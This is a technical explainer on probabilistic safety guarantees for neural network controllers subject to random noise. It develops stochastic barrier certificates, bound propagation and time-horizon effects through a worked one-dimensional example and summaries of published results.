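# Probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers under random disturbances

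## Neural controllers, random disturbances and the probability of staying safe

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. Many times a second, it maps the system's state (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt) to a command for the motors. Engineers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. This training optimises average performance, which can be very good, but Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* that most reinforcement learning algorithms do not consider safety constraints.

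Random disturbances such as gusts of wind, worn bearings and imprecise sensors mean that the same command in the same state can lead to different outcomes, so a guarantee that the system will never enter a dangerous state is often false. A probabilistic safety guarantee is a weaker, proven claim that the system will avoid dangerous states with at least a stated probability, such as 0.99. Simulation alone does not prove such a claim, because a drone that crashes on average once in 500 flights still has about a 13% chance of completing 1,000 simulated flights without a crash.

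The mathematics predates the popularity of neural controllers. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) gave the problem of staying safe the step-by-step formulation that later work uses. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) did the same for reaching a goal while staying safe.

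### The closed loop as a Markov process

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Write x(k) for the state at step k, u(k) for the controller's action and v(k) for the disturbance, or noise. The system then evolves by

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), v(k)), with u(k) = π(x(k)),

or x' = f(x, u, v) for short, where x' is the next state. The function f describes the physics. The function π is the policy, the rule that turns a state into an action; here it is the neural network. The noise v(k) is a fresh draw at every step, always from the same distribution and independent of all earlier draws. The system and its controller together form the closed loop: each action changes the state, and the new state determines the next action.

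Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the action is simply π(x), and the equation becomes x' = f(x, π(x), v). The next state depends only on the current state and the fresh noise, so the current state alone determines the distribution of the next one, however the system got there. A random process with this property is a Markov process. This holds for a network of any size, because the trained network is a fixed function.

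The Markov property depends on the noise being independent from one time step to the next. Abate and colleagues give the example of a heating system in which one heater at a time warms one of several rooms while Gaussian noise disturbs the temperatures. If the noise at different times were correlated, past temperatures would carry information about the next one. Noise in different rooms at the same moment may be correlated. A gust that hits two rotors at once therefore fits the model, but one that lasts for several steps is a problem.

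Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, prove that, under mild continuity conditions, no policy with memory or randomised actions can be safer than the best deterministic policy that uses only the current state and the step number.

### What a guarantee asserts

Stating a guarantee takes three sets of states and a number. Let I be the set of initial states from which the system may start, A the unsafe set (the states to avoid) and G the target set (the goal). The safe set is everything outside A. The number is the horizon H, which is how many steps the guarantee covers. The safety probability from an initial state x₀ is

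Safety(x₀) = P( x(k) ∉ A for every k = 0, 1, …, H, given x(0) = x₀ ).

In words, it is the chance that the whole path up to step H avoids the unsafe set. The reach-avoid probability is

ReachAvoid(x₀) = P( for some k ≤ H, x(k) ∈ G and x(j) ∉ A for every j ≤ k, given x(0) = x₀ ),

the chance that the system gets to the target within H steps without entering the unsafe set first. Žikelić and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must reach its destination without leaving its lanes, and they set no deadline, so that H is infinite. A parked car has a perfect safety probability and a reach-avoid probability of zero. Note also that the reach-avoid formula covers the path only up to arrival: a car that reaches its destination and then rolls into a ditch still counts as a success.

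A guarantee is a number p together with a proof that Safety(x₀) ≥ p, or ReachAvoid(x₀) ≥ p, for every x₀ in I. Since p is a lower bound, the true probability may be well above it. The bound holds for the worst starting point in I rather than on average. Abate and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, in which they fix an acceptable failure probability ε and look for the initial states whose safety probability is at least 1 − ε.

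### A running example in one dimension

Most of the ideas in this field fit into a system small enough to check by hand:

x' = x + u + v,

where x is a single number, the noise v is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, the system starts somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25, and H = 10. One can think of x as a vehicle's sideways distance from the middle of its lane.

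When the controller is off (u = 0), the state drifts at random. Laurenti and Lahijanian, who use this case to compare methods, report a true safety probability of 0.9884, or a failure probability of 0.0116. The worst starting points are the two ends of the initial interval; from the middle, the failure probability is only about 0.002. The definition refers to the whole path because a system can leave the safe set and return. After ten steps the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.316, so a system that started at 0.25 is outside the safe set at step 10 with probability of about 0.0089. The remaining 0.0027 or so is the probability that it left the safe set earlier but was back inside at step 10.

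Now switch the controller on, with u = −0.5x. A very small neural network computes this rule exactly. It needs two hidden units of the standard ReLU type, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise:

π(x) = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x).

Only the first term is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. Both give −0.5x, so the closed loop becomes x' = 0.5x + v. Each step halves the distance from the centre before adding the noise v.

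The failure probability is now below 10⁻¹⁵. Because everything is linear and Gaussian, the state after k steps is Gaussian, with mean 0.5ᵏ · x(0) and variance 0.01 · (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/4ᵏ⁻¹). From the worst start, 0.25, the mean is 0.125 after one step and 0.0625 after two, while the standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.112 and then levels off below 0.116. The edge of the safe set is closest at step 2, when it is (1 − 0.0625)/0.1118 ≈ 8.39 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by that much with probability about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. There are two edges and ten steps, so the total failure probability is at most twenty times this, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. This bound depends entirely on the Gaussian formula holding more than eight standard deviations from the mean.

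Because this example has known true probabilities of staying safe, 0.9884 with the controller off and more than 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ with it on, we can use it to measure how conservative a method is. A sound method never certifies a probability higher than the true one, and the gap between the two shows how much it underestimates safety. Nobody knows the true probability for a realistic network and realistic physics, so the same comparison can't be made there.

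### The exact probability, computed backwards

There is an exact recipe for the safety probability of any closed loop of this kind. Let V(k, x) be the probability that a system in state x at step k is unsafe at that step or at some later step up to H. Then

V(H, x) = 1 if x is in A, and 0 otherwise;

V(k, x) = 1 if x is in A, and otherwise the expected value of V(k+1, x'), where x' = f(x, π(x), v).

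The recursion starts at the horizon and works back to step 0, and Safety(x₀) = 1 − V(0, x₀). To derive the recursion, Abate and colleagues assign each step of a path the value 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it is not, then multiply these values together. The product is 1 exactly when the whole path is safe, so its expected value is the safety probability. Because of the Markov property, they can compute this expectation one step at a time, beginning with the last.

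In the running example with the controller off, V(9, x) is the chance that a single draw of noise carries the state out. At x = 0.9 the edge is one standard deviation away and V(9, 0.9) ≈ 0.16. At x = 0.5 the edge is five standard deviations away and V(9, 0.5) is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. One step earlier there are two chances to fail, and V(8, 0.9) rises to about 0.29. V(8, 0.9) is an average of the whole curve V(9, ·), weighted by the Gaussian density around 0.9. Computing V(7, ·) in turn requires V(8, ·) at every point, and so on back to step 0.

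Exact computation fails here because a continuous state space has uncountably many states, each needs its own integral, and the integrals have no closed formula once a neural network is part of f(x, π(x), v). Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the exact safety probability generally cannot be computed even for simple linear systems. In one dimension, numerical integration on a fine grid gives a good approximation, but without a proven error bound it is not a guarantee. In higher dimensions even the approximation becomes impractical. For the six variables of a rigid body's position and orientation, a grid with 200 points per axis has 6.4 × 10¹³ points. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, call the direct approach computationally intractable for high-dimensional systems.

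Proofs therefore replace V with a simpler upper bound. If a function is at least V(0, x) for every initial state x, then one minus its largest value over those states is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Barrier certificates use a single function of the state as the upper bound, while interval models use a finite table with one entry per region. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that both approximate the same recursion.

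Reach-avoid problems use a similar recursion, but its value W(k, x) is a probability of success, whereas V is a probability of failure. W is 1 on the target set, 0 on the unsafe set, and the expected value of W(k+1, x') elsewhere. At the horizon, it is 1 on the target set and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues point out that a safety proof needs an upper bound on V, while a reach-avoid proof needs a lower bound on W. A technique that only produces overestimates can therefore prove safety but not a reach-avoid guarantee.

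### Bounding the network over a region

Whatever replaces V, the proof must show that inequalities involving the neural network hold over whole regions of states, because checking only sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked. Proofs mostly use two tools to do this.

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which |g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L · |a − b| holds for all a and b. It is the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two inputs, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. Knowing L extends a check at one point to a neighbourhood, so a finite grid of checks can cover a continuous region. For example, if g(a) = −0.1 and L = 2, then g cannot rise above 0 within a distance of 0.05 from a. The fastest way to bound L for a network is to multiply the constants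 of its layers, but this gives an overestimate. For the two-unit network above, the product is √2 · √0.5 = 1, twice the true value of 0.5. Overestimates increase the number of checks needed, because doubling L halves the permitted grid spacing, which in n dimensions means 2ⁿ times as many points. Tighter methods exist, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) describes existing approaches as either conservative or reliant on optimisation problems that scale badly, and offers closed-form bounds as a compromise.

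Bound propagation passes a box of inputs, instead of a single point, through the network layer by layer, so that the final box is certain to contain every possible output. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the lower bound of a layer Wx + b uses the lower ends of the input intervals for positive weights and the upper ends for negative weights. The upper bound does the reverse, and a ReLU replaces negative endpoints with 0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks this as the fastest and loosest of the main methods. The running example shows where the looseness comes from. For x between 0.2 and 0.4, the network's output lies between −0.2 and −0.1, which interval propagation finds exactly. But adding the two intervals to bound x + π(x) gives 0 to 0.3, although the true range is 0.1 to 0.2, because the sum ignores that both terms depend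 on the same x.

More refined methods carry linear functions of the input through the network instead of numbers, which here recovers the exact range. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses such linear bounds, and when a bound is too loose to give an answer, it splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, apply it to closed loops and report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once. The verifier is a large piece of software and may contain mistakes, so *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof language Lean, has a mode in which Lean checks the bounds that an outside verifier has produced.

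The closed loops in Li and colleagues' tutorial have no noise, so a box of this kind encloses the state just before the disturbance arrives. Once noise is added, the tightness of the bound strongly affects the certified probability. If x + π(x) is at most 0.2, the next state exceeds 1 only when the noise exceeds eight standard deviations, which has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The looser bound of 0.3 reduces the margin to seven standard deviations and raises the certified probability by a factor of about two thousand, to about 1.3 × 10⁻¹², even though the network and the states are the same.

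## Stochastic barrier certificates

A stochastic barrier certificate, or barrier for short, gives an upper bound on the failure probability V(0, x) from conditions on a single time step. It works like a danger score that is low in the states where the system starts, at least 1 in unsafe states, and slow to rise on average.

Formally, a barrier is a function B of the state that satisfies four conditions for some non-negative numbers η and β:

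- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in the unsafe set A;
- B(x) ≤ η for every x in the initial set I;
- E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe x, where x' = f(x, π(x), v).

The expectation E averages over the noise v. So η limits the score at the start, and β limits how much the score can grow in one step on average. If B meets all four conditions, then for every x₀ in I

Safety(x₀) ≥ 1 − (η + βH).

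Only the last condition involves the physics and the network, and it covers a single step, so the proof does not require tracking the system through all H steps.

### Why the bound holds

The proof follows the backward recursion for the failure probability V(k, x). The claim is that, for every state and every step,

V(k, x) ≤ B(x) + (H − k)β.

At the horizon k = H, the claim is V(H, x) ≤ B(x). This is true because V(H, x) is 1 on the unsafe set, where B is at least 1, and 0 elsewhere, where B is at least 0.

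Now suppose the claim holds at step k+1. If x is unsafe, then V(k, x) = 1 ≤ B(x) and there is nothing more to prove. If x is safe, then

V(k, x) = E[V(k+1, x')] ≤ E[B(x')] + (H − k − 1)β ≤ B(x) + (H − k)β.

The first inequality uses the claim at step k+1, and the second uses the bound on expected growth. Repeating the argument back to step 0 gives V(0, x₀) ≤ B(x₀) + βH ≤ η + βH.

Laurenti and Lahijanian point to two places where this argument loses accuracy. First, B is usually above zero on safe states, where V(H, x) is zero. Second, β is the largest expected growth of B anywhere in the safe set, and the bound adds it at every step, even if the system almost never visits the states where B grows that fast.

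An older proof is easiest to see when β = 0. The score is then a supermartingale for as long as the system is safe, meaning that its expected next value is never above its current value. A gambler's money is also a supermartingale if every game is fair or unfavourable. A gambler who starts with 25 cents and never goes into debt therefore reaches a dollar with probability at most 1/4, because a higher probability would make their expected holdings exceed 25 cents.

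To bound the failure probability with a barrier, we freeze the process when it first enters the unsafe set, so that its score stays the same from then on. The frozen score is still a supermartingale, so its expected value at step H is at most η. Every path that failed has a score of at least 1, and every other path has a score of at least 0, so the failure probability is at most the expected score, and therefore at most η. The general result is the maximal inequality for non-negative supermartingales, which bounds the probability that a process starting at M₀ ever reaches the level λ by M₀/λ.

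This inequality does not depend on the horizon, so with β = 0 the bound holds for all time. Most systems have no useful bound of this kind, because Gaussian noise eventually carries any system out of a bounded safe set, and a barrier with β = 0 then needs η ≥ 1. For β > 0, the same argument applies to M(k) = B(x(k)) + (H − k)β, where the second term is an allowance for the remaining steps. At each step, the allowance falls by β and B rises by at most β on average, so M is a supermartingale. M starts at no more than η + βH and is at least 1 when the system enters the unsafe set, which gives the same bound as before.

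### From Lyapunov functions to barrier certificates

Barriers developed from Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove stability. A Lyapunov function resembles an energy, and if it falls along every path, the system must settle down. Kushner (1966), in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, adapted the idea to random systems and bounded the probability that a function of a Markov process ever exceeds a given level. In *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) derive the η + βH bound from a theorem in Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*.

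The theory did not provide a way to find the function. Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, thought it too early to judge the method because so much depended on finding suitable Lyapunov functions. Four decades later, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, showed that for systems with polynomial dynamics, a computer can search for the function by convex optimisation, for which efficient solvers exist. As Santoyo and colleagues recount, this stochastic version required the function's value to be a supermartingale and covered unlimited time. In 2012, Steinhardt and Tedrake relaxed that requirement for finite horizons by letting the expected value rise by a constant per step. They also used exponential functions instead of the polynomials used by Prajna and colleagues.

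### The running example with the controller off

With the controller off, the running example is x' = x + v over ten steps. Try B(x) = x². It is never negative, and it is at least 1 outside the safe set. Its largest value on the initial set is η = 0.25² = 0.0625. For the growth condition,

E[(x + v)²] = x² + 2x·E[v] + E[v²] = x² + 0.01,

so β = 0.01 at every state. The certified safety probability is 1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375. The true value is 0.9884. In terms of failure, the bound is 0.1625 against a true 0.0116, or fourteen times too high.

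Laurenti and Lahijanian ran several automatic searches on this system. Polynomial barriers gave 0.8275 at degree 4, 0.8379 at degree 8, and 0.8386 at degrees 12 and 16. A neural network barrier with two hidden layers of 32 neurons gave 0.802, which is worse than x². A numerical search can miss a good barrier even when a simple one exists. At degree 2 the solver returned only 0.001, although x² gives 0.8375, as substitution confirms. The degree-4 result is also lower than it could be, because degree-4 polynomials include x².

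Laurenti and Lahijanian also tried the function that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. It equals V(H, x) and has η = 0, but the certified safety probability is 0. From a state at the edge of the safe set, the next draw of noise carries the system out with probability 1/2, so β = 0.5 and βH = 5. A good barrier has to rise gradually, so that its expected growth is small from every state.

The form of the bound prevents any barrier, including a polynomial of higher degree, from certifying a safety probability close to 0.9884 here. The proof also holds for runs that end at a random time, with their average length in place of H, so η + 10β must be at least the failure probability under every stopping rule whose runs last ten steps on average. For runs starting at 0.25, one such rule stops a run as soon as the state falls below about 0.19 and otherwise lets it continue until it leaves the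 safe set. Most runs stop early, which lets the rest last longer while keeping the average at ten, and about 13% of all runs end in failure. Even the best barrier can therefore certify only about 0.87.

### The running example with the controller on

With the controller on, the closed loop is x' = 0.5x + v. For B = x²,

E[(0.5x + v)²] = 0.25x² + 0.01,

so the expected growth is 0.01 − 0.75x². This is negative over most of the safe set, which reflects the pull of the controller. But β is the maximum, and the maximum is still 0.01, at x = 0, where noise can only push the state outwards. The certified failure probability is 0.1625, exactly as it was without a controller.

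A steeper function does far better. Take B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)), which is positive everywhere and at least 1 outside the safe set. On the initial set,

η = exp(30 × (0.0625 − 1)) = exp(−28.125) ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻¹³.

The growth condition needs a standard formula for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, valid when 2λσ² < 1:

E[exp(λ(m + v)²)] = exp(λm² / (1 − 2λσ²)) / √(1 − 2λσ²).

Here λ = 30, σ² = 0.01 and m = 0.5x, so 1 − 2λσ² = 0.4 and

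E[B(x')] = 1.581 · exp(18.75x² − 30).

The expected growth is therefore exp(−30) · (1.581 · exp(18.75x²) − exp(30x²)). It is largest at x = 0, which gives β = 0.581 · exp(−30) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The new bound is η + 10β ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻¹³ + 5.4 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹², an improvement by a factor of more than 10¹¹ for the same system and controller. However, the expected growth is finite only because Gaussian tails decay so quickly.

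The table shows the certified upper bound on the failure probability for a few barriers, all computed in the same way.

| Barrier | Controller off | Controller on |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.1625 | 0.1625 |
| x⁴ | 0.607 | 0.0075 |
| x⁸ | no guarantee | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| exp(30(x² − 1)) | no guarantee | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| True failure probability | 0.0116 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |

Steeper functions help only when the controller is on. With it off, nothing pulls the state back from the edge of the safe set, and a steep function has large expected growth there. Even with 30 replaced by the best value, about 0.8, the exponential certifies a safety probability of only 0.31, compared with 0.8375 from x². The certified probability therefore depends on both the system and the class of functions searched, and a weak bound is not evidence that the system is unsafe.

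### Searching for polynomial barriers

The main tool for polynomials is sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, and finding such a decomposition is a convex problem. To impose a condition on only part of the state space, the search adds a multiplier. In the running example the unsafe set is where x² − 1 ≥ 0, so the solver looks for a sum-of-squares polynomial λ(x) such that

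B(x) − 1 − λ(x)(x² − 1)

is itself a sum of squares. Wherever x² − 1 is non-negative, this forces B(x) ≥ 1. With B = x² and λ = 1 the expression is exactly zero, which passes. The growth condition fits the same scheme if the dynamics are polynomial, because the expected value of a polynomial in Gaussian noise is again a polynomial in the state.

Santoyo and colleagues compared such bounds with simulation on a two-variable model of population growth over two time steps. With barriers of degree 8, the certified failure probabilities were 0.069, 0.342 and 0.574 for noise levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The simulated frequencies were 0.006, 0.051 and 0.118, so even over this short horizon the bounds were about five to twelve times the simulated values.

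Neural networks are not polynomials, so *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) divides the safe set into small regions and uses bound propagation to enclose the network between two linear functions on each region. It then replaces the network's output with a free variable y and requires the growth condition to hold for every y between the two linear functions. The true output is one of these values, so the condition holds for the network too. However, B must also satisfy the condition for outputs the network never produces.

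Each test network represents a whole closed loop, learned from data on a system under an expert controller, and Gaussian noise is added to the network's output. The guarantee covers only the learned model, so it doesn't account for differences between the model and the real machine. The systems were a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a wheeled Husky robot that has to stay in a lane, and an acrobot (a pendulum with two links). They had between two and six state variables, and all barriers had degree 4.

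Tighter enclosures gave much higher certified safety probabilities. For a pendulum network with one hidden layer and 120 regions, constant bounds on each region certified a probability of 0.468, while linear bounds certified 0.995. Deeper networks were harder to certify. With five hidden layers, linear bounds reached only 0.492, even with 1,920 regions. For the cart with a one-layer network, increasing the number of regions from 960 to 3,840 raised the certified probability from 0.375 to 0.599 and the computing time from 18 to 225 minutes. The certified probability was 0 for the five-variable Husky model at every partition size tested, and at most 0.088 for the acrobot.

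These numbers fit the formula only if H = 1 or if the listed β already includes the factor H. One row pairs a β of 0.868 with a safety probability of 0.030, and applying that β over even two steps would leave no guarantee. The numbers are best used to compare enclosures and networks, since they don't show how long any of these systems stays safe.

Mazouz and colleagues also use the barrier to repair a controller. The growth condition gives a separate value of β for each region, which shows them which regions weaken the bound. In those regions they add a correction that steers the system towards the minimum of B. For a two-layer pendulum network, fewer than a quarter of the 480 regions needed a correction. For the acrobot, the corrections raised the certified probability from 0.088 to 0.951.

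### Neural networks as barriers

Polynomials of moderate degree fit awkward shapes badly. Neural networks are more flexible, so *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) trains one as the barrier. The training penalises violations of the first two conditions and large values of η + βH. It evaluates both penalties on small boxes around sampled states, so the network also learns to satisfy the conditions between samples.

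Training does not prove that B satisfies the conditions, so a separate step verifies them. This step divides the state space into boxes and bounds B above and below by linear functions on each box. To bound the expected value, it also divides the range of the noise into cells and weights the bound on each cell by the probability that the noise falls there. Each condition then becomes a set of linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and a linear objective. To keep the number of boxes manageable, a branch-and-bound scheme starts with a few large boxes, discards those that cannot affect the result, and splits the rest along the dimension that contributes most to the uncertainty.

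Mathiesen and colleagues tested neural barriers with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on three systems. On a two-dimensional linear system, the neural barrier certified a safety probability of 0.99997 but took hours, while a polynomial of degree 15 certified 0.99976 in minutes. The gap in certified probability was much wider on a two-dimensional system with polynomial dynamics, where the neural barrier certified 0.992. Polynomials of degree 8 and 13 certified only 0.233 and 0.681, and the search at degree 15 failed. On a three-dimensional car model, the neural barrier certified 0.870, while the polynomial search either ran out of memory or returned 0.

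To handle unbounded noise, Mathiesen and colleagues set B to 0 outside the region they model and treat the process as stopped there. A jump from the safe set over the unsafe set and out of the modelled region then adds nothing to the bound, so the region must be large enough that such jumps are negligible.

### Piecewise constant barriers

The expectation E[B(x')] is hard to handle because it combines B, the dynamics and the noise. It becomes a simple sum if B is constant on each cell of a partition. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, give each cell i a value bᵢ and set B to 1 on the unsafe set. The growth condition for a state x in cell i becomes

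Σⱼ bⱼ · P(x' in cell j) + P(x' in A) ≤ bᵢ + β.

The probabilities on the left vary with x inside the cell, so the paper computes a lower and an upper bound for each one and requires the inequality to hold for every combination of probabilities that lies within these bounds and sums to 1. The values bᵢ must therefore be optimized against the worst-case probabilities. The paper uses linear programming duality to turn this problem into a single linear program with the same optimum. It also presents a gradient descent method for larger problems and reports results for systems with up to eight dimensions.

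One of their examples is the running example's controlled loop, x' = 0.5x + v, in two dimensions with a non-convex safe set. Over ten steps, a polynomial barrier of degree 30 certified a safety probability of 0.075 after 197 seconds. A neural barrier reached 0.93 after an hour, and the piecewise constant barrier did so after 69 seconds. The polynomial did poorly because a single smooth polynomial cannot closely follow the shape of the safe set.

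*Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) extends the linear program to choose the controller together with the barrier. This controller applies one fixed action in each cell, so it is a lookup table rather than a neural network. All the tests use a horizon of 50 steps. For an unstable two-dimensional linear system, 100 cells were enough to certify a safety probability of at least 0.98 in under three seconds. With an obstacle in the middle of the safe set, the certified bound was 0.96, and 6 of 500 simulated runs (1.2%) hit the obstacle or left the safe set. For a model of three heated rooms, the method certified 0.95 with 900 cells, whereas the bound without the controller was 0.

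The hardest test case was a wheeled robot with four state variables. With 2,400 cells, the solver found η = 0.02 and β = 0.0006, which gives a safety probability of at least 1 − (0.02 + 50 × 0.0006) = 0.95. None of the 500 simulated runs failed. The computation took about 66 minutes. For K cells, the linear program has 3K² + 8K + 2 variables, or about 17 million for this robot. At a fixed resolution, K grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

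## How guarantees depend on the time horizon

The bound 1 − (η + βH) falls by β with each step added to the horizon H, so it eventually reaches zero and guarantees nothing. For the wheeled robot above, this happens after about 1,630 steps. Part of the decline reflects a real increase in risk, because a system that runs for longer has more chances to fail, and the rest comes from the method.

The effect of the time horizon depends on what is guaranteed. A guarantee may state that the system stays safe for H steps, that it stays safe forever, or that it eventually reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, which is a reach-avoid guarantee with no deadline. A longer horizon can only lower the probability of staying safe, but it can only raise the reach-avoid probability because the system has more time to reach the target.

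### Why "safe for ever" can have probability zero

In the running example, the safe set is bounded and Gaussian noise enters at every step. A controller can only choose the centre of the next state's distribution. Its best choice is the middle of the safe set, and even then the noise carries the state out with probability q = P(|v| > 1) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ at each step. For any neural network controller, however well trained, the probability of staying in the safe set for H steps is therefore at most (1 − q)ᴴ, which tends to 0 as H grows.

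On average, the system stays safe for a little over 100 steps with the controller off and about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps with it on, which is nearly 70 million years at 100 steps a second. The probability of staying safe forever is zero in both cases, so it is useless for comparing them.

Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the probability of staying safe for ever can be positive only if the safe set contains a region that the system never leaves once inside. A lemma in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) has a short proof of this. Let m be the highest such probability from any starting state, and suppose that m is above zero and that some state attains it. The probability at that state is an average of the probabilities at the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as 0. None of these is above m, so the average can equal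 m only if the next state is certain to be safe and to have probability m too. The same then holds at every later step, so the system stays safe for ever and m is 1. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for systems whose controller has not yet been chosen. Unless the safe set contains a region where some policy can keep the system for ever, the system leaves the safe set with probability 1 under every policy.

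Bounded noise can create such a region. Suppose we cut the Gaussian off at ±0.5, or five standard deviations. With the controller on, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the centre, so the system never leaves the safe set. The cut changes the noise distribution by less than one part in a million, yet it raises the probability of staying safe for ever from 0 to 1. Over ten steps, the same change alters the safety probability by at most about 6 × 10⁻⁶. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) makes the general point that a bound on a model's one-step error does not generally extend to an infinite horizon. With the controller off, bounded noise doesn't help, because the state still drifts out.

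A safety guarantee can also hold forever if the noise vanishes at a safe state. If the controlled system were x' = 0.5x + xv, it would stay at 0 after reaching it. For B = x², the expected next value of B is 0.26x², so β = 0, and the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375.

The third option is to end the task when the system reaches a target. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that a system under Gaussian noise may reach its target with positive probability even though it is certain to leave a bounded safe set eventually. In the running example with the controller on, suppose the target is the set of states within 0.12 of the centre. The expected growth of x², 0.01 − 0.75x², is positive only within about 0.116 of the centre. This region lies inside the target, where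 a reach-avoid proof does not need the growth condition. So β = 0 everywhere else, and the system reaches the target before leaving the safe set with probability at least 0.9375, with no deadline. The proof also requires that the system not stay between the target and the edge of the safe set forever, which the Gaussian noise guarantees.

### Losing a fraction instead of a fixed amount

The linear bound adds the worst-case β at every step, so with B = x² and the controller on, it gives no guarantee from step 94 onwards.

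Santoyo and colleagues obtain a tighter form by taking account of the controller's pull. For every safe x, they require

E[B(x')] ≤ B(x)/α + β, with α ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ β < 1.

The other barrier conditions stay the same, with η < 1. The failure probability over H steps is then at most

- 1 − (1 − η)(1 − β)ᴴ, if α > 1 and αβ/(α − 1) ≤ 1;
- ηα⁻ᴴ + (1 − α⁻ᴴ) · αβ/(α − 1), if α > 1 and αβ/(α − 1) > 1;
- η + βH, if α = 1.

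The quantity αβ/(α − 1) is the value of B at which pull and growth balance. If this value is at most 1, each step reduces the remaining safety probability by a fraction β of that probability, instead of by β.

The proof again works backwards. Suppose that with h − 1 steps left, the probability of staying safe from x' is at least (1 − B(x'))(1 − β)ʰ⁻¹. Averaging over the noise gives a probability of at least (1 − B(x)/α − β)(1 − β)ʰ⁻¹ from a safe state x with h steps left. The first bracket is at least (1 − B(x))(1 − β) whenever β ≤ 1 − 1/α, which is the condition αβ/(α − 1) ≤ 1 rearranged. The probability of staying safe for all h steps is therefore at least (1 − B(x))(1 − β)ʰ.

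In the running example with the controller on, E[B(x')] = 0.25x² + 0.01, so α = 4 and β = 0.01. The balance value is about 0.013, well below 1. Over ten steps, the new bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.9375 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.152, compared with 0.1625 from the linear bound. Over 100 steps, the new bound still guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.343. With the controller off, nothing pulls the state back, so only the linear bound is useful.

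The improvement is smallest where the bound is already good, because (1 − β)ᴴ is almost the same as 1 − βH when βH is small. The first formula does not include α, so a controller that quarters x² at every step gets no better a bound than one that shrinks it by just over 1%. A steeper barrier matters far more, and with exp(30(x² − 1)) even the linear bound lasts for about 1.8 × 10¹³ steps.

Searching for α and B together is not a convex problem, so Santoyo and colleagues fix α, solve for B, and repeat over a grid of α values. They compared their bound with Steinhardt and Tedrake's constant-growth bound on a one-dimensional continuous-time system. Theirs was tighter, especially under strong noise, where the older bound gave no guarantee.

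All these formulas give lower bounds on the safety probability. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) adds conditions that give upper bounds in discrete time. With both bounds, an engineer can tell whether a low certified probability is due to a dangerous system or a poor certificate.

### Certificates that change with time

A barrier may also depend on the number of steps left. It can then follow the exact failure probability through time instead of covering every step with one function. For the running example with the controller off, take

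B(x, h) = exp(0.28125h) · cosh(7.5x) / cosh(7.5),

where h is the number of steps left and cosh(z) = (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)/2. This function is at least 1 on the unsafe set. One step of noise multiplies the expected value of cosh(7.5x) by exp(0.28125), and having one step fewer left divides B by the same factor, so B has no expected growth at all. The failure probability is therefore at most B(0.25, 10) ≈ 0.0615. No fixed barrier in the linear bound can get below about 0.13 here, and the true value is 0.0116.

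*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) searches for a separate polynomial at each step. This also allows the unsafe set to move, for example when the obstacle is another vehicle.

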